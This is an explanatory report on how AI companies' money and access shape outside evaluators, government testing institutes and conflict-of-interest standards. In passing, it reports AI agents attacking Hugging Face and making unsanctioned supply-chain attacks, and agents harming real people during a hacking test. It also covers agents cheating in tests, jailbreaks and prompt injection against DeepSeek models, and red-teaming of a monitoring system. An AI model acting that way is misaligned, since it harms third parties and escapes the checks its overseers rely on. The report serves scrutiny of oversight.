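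The row on persuasion and flattery fits that explanation less well, since academics neglected these subjects just as much. Strauss and colleagues found no paper from either group on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. But the row has only six company papers, and some of those may not be about users at all, because its keywords included "reward-hacking", which is when a model finds a way to score well in training without doing the task properly.

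The comparison also sorts papers by where their authors work, not by who paid. It would count a university study funded by an OpenAI grant as academic, so company money could have more influence than the table suggests.

Besides profit, Strauss and colleagues blame the neglect of everyday harms on what they call "x-risk" ideology, a focus on unlikely but catastrophic dangers. They believe this ideology spread through the companies and then into academia. If they are right, a donor with no product to sell could neglect the same harms as a company because the staff of both worry about the same catastrophe. A company's neglect of a subject is therefore weak evidence that it is protecting its sales. The companies also devoted a somewhat larger share of their papers to safety and reliability than the universities did, 16% against 12%.

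### Who decides what the public sees

Employees usually need the company's approval to publish a study. Miles Brundage, who later led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*, left OpenAI in October 2024 partly because of limits on publishing, which Gizmodo quotes him as saying had "become too much". He explained that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to write on everything he cared about. Brundage recalls in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that his teams started the company's programme of outside testers and led the work on its first system cards. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was breaking up the last of these teams and moving its members elsewhere in the company.

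The 2025 accusations about OpenAI's economic research are more specific. Tom Cunningham, an economist who now works at METR, left OpenAI that September. In a parting message, he described a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to a WIRED report quoted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. OpenAI had published a study in 2023 of which kinds of work AI might affect most. DigiconAsia reports that WIRED's anonymous sources said the company had since cut back on similar research.

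OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered Cunningham's concerns in an internal memo, arguing that OpenAI, as a leading AI developer, should help solve the technology's problems as well as point them out. This is a reasonable aim, but neither the memo nor OpenAI's statement about the team's wider scope addresses whether anyone blocked or discouraged an unwelcome finding. A policy of publishing problems only when a solution is ready could keep bad news from the public for years, even if everyone involved meant well.

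The accusation is more plausible because OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, answers to Chris Lehane, who runs the company's global affairs and its lobbying. Chatterji's team reported that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. That estimate may well be right, and it is useful, but it leaves out any jobs lost.

Companies can also control publication for competitive reasons. Strauss and colleagues found signs that public research on generative AI fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They cite a suggestion that DeepMind was holding work back from rivals, but note that it had also shifted from pure research to building Google's Gemini products. Either explanation would leave the public with less research, even if none of the findings were embarrassing.

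A company can change a benchmark score after publishing it. Fortune (2026) tracked the scores in OpenAI's launch post for its Astra model that September. The score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours and was back up to 83% the next day. The score for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, fell from 83% to 80.5% and then recovered. While they lasted, both drops made Astra look better. They may have been honest, hurried mistakes, and OpenAI said that it always checks its results and that changes between drafts and final versions are normal. Outside testing leaves less room for doubt. OpenAI reported a score of 99.99% for Astra on the ARC Prize Foundation's test, and the foundation's own assessment, under particular conditions, was 99.9%.

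### Grants to outside researchers

A grant usually gives a company less control than employment or a contract like the one for FrontierMath. The main AI companies set up the AI Safety Fund in 2023 through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, with some money from philanthropists. That December, OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for research on how to control AI systems that are smarter than people. Anthropic runs a fellowship that pairs outside researchers with its own staff.

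Even when the judging is fair, the funder chooses many of the questions that get studied. It does this when it writes the call for proposals or, in a fellowship, when its staff choose which projects they will supervise. A researcher who wants to know whether chatbots make teenagers lonely is unlikely to get funding from a programme on supervising superhuman AI.

Whether researchers can publish freely depends on the terms of the grant and on what they need from the company. Someone who studies a publicly available model doesn't need the company's permission to publish unless the grant agreement requires it. Someone who needs confidential records may have to let the company read the paper first. A fund that several companies pay into makes it harder for any one of them to punish a grantee. This may have helped FAR.AI, whose supporters include such a fund, publish its criticism of Gemini. A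 shared fund offers less protection when a finding would hurt all the companies, for example by strengthening the case for costly regulation.

### The case for taking the money

AI companies can pay for work that nobody else can do as well, because they have the unreleased models, the usage records and staff who understand both. They can also pay for work that lacks other funding. Epoch AI had already asked other funders about FrontierMath, so without OpenAI the benchmark might have been smaller, been released later or never been made.

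Companies do publish unflattering results. In April 2025 OpenAI reported the results of its own test, which it could have left out, showing that its new o4-mini model made things up in answer to 48% of a set of questions about people, three times the rate of its older o1 model.

Epoch AI's projects for OpenAI in 2026 included an audit of FrontierMath's data. In June, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it released a new version of the benchmark that corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, owned it and used it to promote o3, and 42% of its problems had contained errors. If the audit led to these corrections, as seems likely, OpenAI paid to expose serious faults in its own benchmark.

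OpenAI also stood to gain from corrections. A model that solves a problem correctly gets no credit when the answer key is wrong, so corrections tend to help the strongest models. This had happened on a small scale in January 2026, when Epoch AI fixed two of the harder problems and all five entries whose scores rose were versions of OpenAI's models. Epoch AI had rerun every model that scored above 10% on the problem with the faulty wording, including Google's, and it published an account of what it changed, which makes the result look less like a favour to the funder.

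## Is an evaluator independent if it takes access but no fee?

An evaluator that takes no fee from a company can still depend on it for access. According to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations of AI models, so a developer can't respond to an unwelcome report by cutting METR's fee. But METR needs the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, and the developer decides whether to grant access again.

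### What companies supply besides money

Some of what companies provide is easy to replace. METR uses "significant free tokens" from AI companies for evaluations, research and engineering. To get a rough sense of the value, suppose six evaluators each use $500 worth of tokens a day for four months, or about 85 working days. At full price they would owe

6 × $500 × 85 = $255,000.

A small nonprofit would struggle to pay that, but METR could. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months.

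Only the developer can provide an unreleased model, the records of how it trained that model, or time with the engineer who can explain a strange result. METR lists 15 evaluation reports and produced 12 of them in partnership with the developer, including every report on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. The three it produced without any company involvement all cover DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download.

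Apollo Research depends on developers in the same way. According to *Scheming research*, Apollo's assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol compared the model with versions saved before its release, which only OpenAI could supply.

An evaluator that takes no fee may still depend on a company for future access. Between March and November 2026, METR published seven reviews or tests of Anthropic's models, safeguards and risk reports. If Anthropic stopped cooperating, METR would lose a good part of what it publishes. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator that needs Anthropic's models, records and staff to do its work arguably fails the operational criterion, even if Anthropic pays it nothing.

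### How fear of losing access could soften a report

METR describes some of this pressure in the notes to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It stands by its conclusions, but says that its reliance on strong working relationships with companies affected the design of the exercise and smaller decisions along the way. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither "solidly defensible" nor especially relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

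Dropping a weak claim is ordinary editing, but a reader of the finished report can't tell whether METR would also have dropped an equally weak claim that made a company look good. The lack of comparisons is a clearer loss, because a business choosing between two AI suppliers would want to know which had the weaker safeguards.

Companies could also leave the exercise, without METR revealing it, at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all stayed. If a fifth company had joined and then left because the early findings looked bad, the public would not have known. The same problem arises when a company publishes only its favorable test results.

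Still, these terms were better than METR's earlier ones. In 2023 METR tried out GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. Some later agreements required it to submit reports for approval. In the 2026 exercise the companies could remove their own confidential information, but they had no right to approve the public report.

The most direct way to find out whether an evaluator softened its findings could be to compare drafts, as in the comparison that exposed Philip Morris's influence on a review of second-hand smoke. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review or redacted any part of it. They report that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that they made minor changes after its comments but changed no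 conclusions. That is reassuring about the last stage of the work, but it can't rule out that an evaluator softened the first draft because it expected complaints.

Outsiders can also see whether a developer keeps working with an evaluator after a harsh report. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR objected to the analysis in general, and particularly to a survey about model use, which it thought was weak evidence about the overall level of risk. By August, METR staff were working inside Anthropic. OpenAI also kept working with METR after a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking its system for monitoring AI agents and published several new weaknesses.

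So an evaluator doesn't automatically lose access by criticizing a company. But companies have good reason to welcome a list of faults they can fix, and METR hasn't yet published anything as damaging to a host as a finding that it should stop training a model. There would be much stronger evidence of pressure if a company ended an evaluator's access soon after such a finding, or if evaluators hoping to return were consistently more lenient than those who weren't.

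### The agreements of late 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise that month, after details emerged of how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Evaluators whose staff work inside a company this way are called embedded evaluators.

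Anthropic announced in October that it had started giving METR this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic supplied the six METR staff with equipment and workspace. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

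| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | No fee; free tokens | Unclear | No fee, under METR's general rule | No fee; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Unclear |
| Access | Employee-like, for six staff | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Models and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Six weeks; a handful of models, selected tests and transcripts | Model internals |
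| Scope | One of three subjects METR proposes to developers | Four agreed claims about whether models subvert control | An agreed training run, within which METR sets priorities | Agreed tests of alignment; OpenAI decides on extra access | Monitoring and debugging of training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| Redaction | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information | Non-public information; no results on internal-only models | Confidential information |
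| Delay | Report came out a week after the work ended | OpenAI can request it | OpenAI can request it | OpenAI can request it | OpenAI can request it |
| Right to describe limits | Yes, including whether findings depend on redacted evidence | Yes, including OpenAI's refusals to confirm information | Unclear | Yes, including requests that OpenAI declined | Unclear |

METR and Transluce have both ruled out a fee. Whether OpenAI pays Apollo or Goodfire is less clear. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The prospect of such a sale could influence an evaluator far more than a fee, although Goodfire's refusal suggests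 it values its independence.

Anthropic pays one of its other evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better.

Transluce has published its terms in the most detail, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's internal tests catch deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable checks before giving outsiders access to valuable secrets, but OpenAI could use the same power to keep out a well-known critic.

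The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious restriction. Transluce will see at least one such model. If it found that the model deceived its testers, it could not publish that result. It could tell OpenAI and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report, and it could say publicly that the restrictions had meaningfully affected its conclusions. METR's worry about rogue deployments concerned this kind of model, because companies use their most capable systems internally before they release them.

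Apollo faces a different restriction, which applies to what its staff learn in conversation. Suppose an OpenAI engineer mentions that a safeguard was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. A reader might therefore learn that Apollo had an unanswered question about safeguards, but not what the engineer said.

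Apollo must also involve OpenAI before talking substantively with any employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This could easily discourage employees from reporting problems quietly. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews help evaluators find their blind spots. She also objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

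OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. Transluce agrees with the critics that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, but it describes the pilot as a first step and expects broader access in early 2027. Mowshowitz points out that nobody forced OpenAI to invite credible evaluators, but he also says the programme falls short of what Altman promised.

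Most of these assessments are also short. Evaluators can examine a set of tests in six weeks, but a company could change those tests the week after the evaluators leave. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every three months.

There is good reason to let a company delay a report that describes a security flaw others could exploit. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. But delay also lets a company announce the fix first, so that readers hear about a solved problem. How much this matters depends on whether the evaluator can publish the dates it found the problem and told the company.

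### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best test so far of what an unpaid evaluator with deep access will publish. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new AI. If AI can improve itself quickly enough, people may have little time to notice a danger and respond.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They conducted about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic provided free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

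METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain and wouldn't have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

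Readers have to take much of this on trust because they can't check whether the redacted evidence supports 1.3 or 3. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster, which is a plausible concern. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions and to list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

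METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then.

It also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of the company's August report. In public, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but said it had "not yet" reached a factor of two. In private, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more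 informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public sentence was accurate according to Anthropic's own central estimate, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.2 or 1.9. An evaluator without inside access could not have detected this kind of framing. METR needed the private report to find it, and could publish the finding only because Anthropic tolerated it.

The assessment is therefore good evidence that METR will contradict its host. It is weaker evidence that METR would publish something its host badly wanted to hide, because it is hard to tell whether Anthropic would have preferred a higher or a lower number. The report came out thirteen days before Anthropic sold its shares to the public, and investors might well like a company whose products are improving twice as fast. But the same finding prompted calls for new regulation.

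### Staff who cross between companies and evaluators

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) reports, citing the disclosures in METR's own report, that one of the evaluators on METR's assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The tie is serious despite the disclosure, because someone who hopes to work at Anthropic has a personal reason to stay on good terms with it, even if METR as an organisation has none. With so few people on the assessment, one person's judgement could also noticeably affect the result, and the redactions make that judgement harder for readers to check.

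People also move from AI companies to the groups that evaluate them. Tom Cunningham, the economist who accused OpenAI's research team of drifting into advocacy, then moved from OpenAI to METR and contributed to METR's Frontier Risk Report. METR began assessing OpenAI for the report about five months after he left the company. Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risk of AI persuading people and contributed to its GPT-4o system card. He later co-wrote a Transluce study that tested GPT-4o.

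A former employee might go easy on old colleagues or hold a grudge. The public record suggests Cunningham was more likely to be critical of OpenAI than protective of it. Former employees also know where to look, and few people have the skills for this work, so excluding all of them would probably make evaluations worse. But readers can't allow for a bias in either direction unless they know the evaluator used to work at the company.

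Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone under audit would normally be considered conflicted, and argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the same rules. He also thinks METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has.

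Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its assessment, that METR can't be a meaningful check. That now looks too strong, since METR corrected a misleading impression that Anthropic had given the public, but he is right that METR can't make Anthropic change anything. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) attributed METR's findings to "an independent monitoring group", a description that leaves out both the redactions and the ties.

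### What the evaluators' own standards require

Evaluators have tried to set rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, from December 2025, lists minimum conditions for outside evaluations and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. One condition is that the company "did not exercise organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. Another is that the evaluator clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. METR used the checklist for its Frontier Risk Report, and Transluce has promised to document its OpenAI pilot the same way.

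On 18 September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, with tougher conditions for embedded evaluators. More than 100 people signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of several evaluation groups. Those groups stand to get more work if companies follow the letter, though they would also take on obligations.

The letter allows independent evaluators to charge a fee, but their pay can't depend on their findings, and they can't be owned or governed by an AI company or do other significant business with one. An evaluator could therefore accept a fixed payment from OpenAI, and one that charged nothing could still fail the other conditions. The letter also recommends that companies use several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. It says evaluators should have the same access as senior employees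 doing similar work, with exceptions for customers' data, and be able to speak to staff one-to-one. They should also be protected from retaliation, including by having funding they can count on after an unflattering report.

Under the letter, a company would have a limited time to make redactions, and could make them only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. Anthropic's right to redact "any non-public information" from METR's assessment was much wider. OpenAI's ban on results about internal-only models is also much wider, and applies even to results that contain no trade secret. OpenAI's restrictions on employee interviews also fall short of the letter, but its choice of four evaluators with different specialisms fits the recommendation for several viewpoints.

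### Are there loopholes in AEF-1?

After Bak-Coleman criticised the forum in November, people involved in it pointed him to AEF-1. He responded in December with an essay identifying five weaknesses in the standard. He also complained that it runs to about 19 pages and cites almost nothing from the large literature on conflicts of interest in other fields.

His first objection is that the checklist omits past and future jobs. Its question covers only evaluation staff who "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors", not someone who quit last month or is waiting for an offer. METR could therefore truthfully answer "No" while one of its evaluators was in talks with Anthropic. Cunningham's recent job at OpenAI didn't appear in the checklist for the Frontier Risk Report either. By contrast, the scientific journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous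 48 months.

Bak-Coleman is right about this question, and the fix is easy. His case against the standard as a whole is weaker, because the general duty to disclose relevant conflicts could cover both a recent job and job talks, and METR did disclose the talks. But evaluators can interpret a general duty differently, and a specific question would leave less room for that. OpenAI's rules for its four assessors already include a section on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which are usually waits before someone can move from one side to the other.

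The second loophole is that the AEF-1 clause barring control by the company under evaluation doesn't bar control by a rival. OpenAI could, in principle, control an evaluator that assessed Anthropic. Goodfire is a milder case, since Anthropic invested in it in April 2025 and it now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds a stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't stop Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that nothing public shows whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. He prefers the approach of two American heart associations, which count ties to a competing manufacturer as relevant and let a panel member with such a tie discuss a recommendation but not vote on it.

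Bak-Coleman also thinks AEF-1 is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues. In his invented example, a man co-founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares and leaves to start an evaluation group. Their father invested in the company, and his charity funds the evaluator. The sister then offers her brother a job while he is evaluating her company. Bak-Coleman says no specific question on the checklist would catch any of this. The general duty again seems broad enough to cover it, since few people would deny that a sister's shares are a potential conflict. The line is harder to draw with friends, particularly in a field where evaluators and developers share an office building.

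Another complaint is that evaluators' donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The clause on control covers only the company under evaluation, and the question on employment covers only the evaluator's staff, so neither would reveal a donor who owns Anthropic shares. METR's rule on gifts goes further than either but doesn't cover such donors. The forum could ask evaluators to name large donors with known holdings in the company or its rivals, although some donors won't reveal what they own.

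The hardest problem on his list is future access. AEF-1's ban on "organizational or financial control" doesn't obviously cover a company that declines to invite an evaluator back. The forum's letter addresses this more directly by calling for protection from retaliation, but the letter is only an appeal and can't be enforced. A company can also nearly always give another reason for ending a voluntary arrangement, such as wanting fresh expertise or lacking staff time to host visitors.

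Bak-Coleman calls the evaluations "clearly captured", which goes beyond his evidence, since he doesn't identify a finding that anyone changed. In its letter, the forum describes its five conditions as incomplete and says that companies and evaluators will need to standardise and enforce rules like these. However much METR disclosed, only a law or a contract that guaranteed several assessments in advance would oblige Anthropic to let it back in.

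## What do governments pay to find out, and what do they leave out?

A government could pass a law that requires AI companies to give evaluators access. It can also test models itself, and because taxes pay for the work, its testers don't need customers or donors. But politicians decide what those testers study. They may also want their country's AI companies to do well, or the government may be buying AI from those companies.

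### Three ways to spend public money

A government can employ its own testers. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm. In work like this, the government chooses the question and keeps the results, though it may have promised the AI company not to publish some of them.

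Research grants leave more to the researcher. The funder sets a broad aim, applicants propose the questions, and the winners normally own and publish what they find. The aim still matters. *Super Intelligence*, a page about AI funding from America's National Science Foundation (NSF), lists the goals as new discoveries, help for American enterprise, a trained workforce and economic competitiveness. Risk isn't on the list, though a scientist can win a grant to study it under those headings. AISI has its own grants for research on risk. In 2024 it offered grants of up to £200,000 for work on AI's effects on society, and awarded 20.

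With a contract, the government specifies the product. AISI paid Epoch AI to ask AI researchers how soon AI might automate their work, and Epoch AI published the answers under its own name. The EU's AI Office has kept more control. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with evaluating AI models, divided by risk into lots such as cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation. Under the European Commission's standard service contract, the EU owns the results, so a contractor can't assume it may publish alarming findings. The AI Office also enforces the EU's AI Act, and it might need to keep evidence confidential while it investigates a company. Epoch AI has worked for the office and also works for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so the office may get some of its evidence from contractors who are also paid by companies it regulates.

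### Two institutes with different resources

AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI), but most of its published work carries the older name.

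| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | £66 million | $10 million |
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff | Less than a third of AISI's total |
| Access to unreleased models | By agreement with the companies | By agreement with the companies |
| Recent reports on American models | Several, some of them critical | Mainly as comparisons in reports on Chinese models |

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the annual budget of CAISI, the American centre, at about an eighth of AISI's, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at a little over a sixth. Coefficient Giving's $36 million grant to Redwood Research was more than three times CAISI's annual budget.

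Neither institute has a legal right to demand a model. AISI works with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere under broader agreements those companies signed with the British government, and it has a research partnership with Google DeepMind. CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives. The same month, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the three new agreements without explanation.

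The AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes a great deal, including findings that are unwelcome to the companies that give it access. In September 2026, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. AISI has also disclosed its own failures, including a routine hacking test in which AI agents it was running took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had behaved that way. Outsiders still can't tell what AISI has held back. It began testing in November 2023 but didn't publish an analysis of trends across its tests until December 2025.

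The American record is patchier. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a June 2026 Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration carried out a new executive order. Within weeks, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked in a letter for the reports to resume (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In November, ABC News carried an Associated Press story that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

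That was an overstatement, because CAISI published assessments of two Chinese models in July and of another after its release in August. CAISI also tests American models before release, but the publications NIST lists appear to include no full report on one since a joint test with Britain in 2024.

Confidentiality is an innocent reason for some of this imbalance, but it can't explain all of it. Anyone can download the Chinese models and publish what they find, whereas an unreleased American model usually comes with a confidentiality agreement. But AISI also depends on agreements with American companies and still publishes critical reports on their models.

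### What the new names changed

Both institutes had "Safety" in their names until 2025. Britain's government replaced it with "Security" in February. ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025) describes a new emphasis on serious risks with security implications, and Security Informed lists cyberattacks, fraud and weapons among these risks. AISI would also work with Ministry of Defence scientists. Ministers said it would not deal with freedom of speech.

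In practice AISI's interests stayed fairly broad. It has since studied how AI persuades people, whether chatbots misinform voters and what makes them flatter users. Strauss and colleagues found that companies and universities both wrote little about persuasion and flattery, so public money has helped fill a gap. But no title on AISI's blog mentions bias against particular groups of people. The renaming probably isn't the cause, because the blog goes back to February 2024, a year before the name changed.

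The American change went further. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced CAISI in a U.S. Department of Commerce statement promising that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". Under its current remit, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The remit also covers foreign models, including any hidden malicious behaviour in them, but doesn't mention such behaviour in American models, which worried METR when it studied rogue deployments.

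CAISI's staff have written about AI agents that cheat in tests and about how to respond to incidents during training. But CAISI's remit also includes protecting American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which could conflict with its work on AI risk. If CAISI found that an American model was dangerous, European regulators could cite the finding to support the rules CAISI is meant to resist.

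### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI published its best-known report in September 2025. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and it chose three from DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. Some were public, and CAISI built others with universities and federal agencies.

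The main findings were unfavourable to DeepSeek:

- The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, by most in hacking and software.
- One American model cost 35% less for similar performance. It was GPT-5 mini, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).
- AI agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work.
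- With a common trick for getting round safeguards (a jailbreak), that DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests. The American models answered 8%.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

Lutnick introduced the report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". He said that American AI "dominates", that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind", and that the report showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. But the report covered only one Chinese company, so it can't show that relying on French or Canadian models is dangerous.

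Whether DeepSeek was far behind depends on the comparison. That December, CAISI published scores for most of the same models, as percentages of tasks solved, in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
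| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

GPT-5 outscored DeepSeek V3.1 on every benchmark. But V3.1 beat gpt-oss, the only American model compared that anyone could download, on six of the eight benchmarks, and it beat Opus 4 on three. A business that wanted to run a model on its own computers could reasonably have taken these results, apart from the security tests, as a reason to choose DeepSeek.

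*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that V3.1 repeated Chinese narratives at rates of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2–3% for the American models. An English-speaking user would have met roughly twice as many of these narratives as with an American model, but few in either case. CAISI had no matching test for the American government's narratives, so its report can't show whether American models repeat them.

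The security results are harder to dismiss. A gap between 94% and 8% is too large to be a matter of wording, and people who rely on AI agents need to know that attackers can easily take over those agents. But the size of the gap may partly reflect the test set-up. CAISI said in a 2026 report that it ran the Chinese models on its own servers and reached the American ones through cloud services, and that using the developers' own services might have changed the results, especially on security. If it did the same in 2025, it compared DeepSeek models with no added safeguards to American models that may have had them. That test is fair for people who download DeepSeek but less so for those who use DeepSeek's own service.

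In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, the developer Hartford calls the report "a political hit piece disguised as science" and says there is no evidence of backdoors or spyware. CAISI's main findings didn't include backdoors or spyware, so he is partly answering Lutnick. His wider claim that the report isn't about security is wrong, because several of its tests measured security directly. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* adds that the evaluators called their findings preliminary and explained the limits of the cost comparison. Lutnick's statement included neither qualification.

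So the measurements mostly hold up when the politics is set aside, but politics affected more than Lutnick's quotation. The White House had chosen which country to study, and the headline findings left out the comparisons in which DeepSeek did well.

### Later tests of Chinese models

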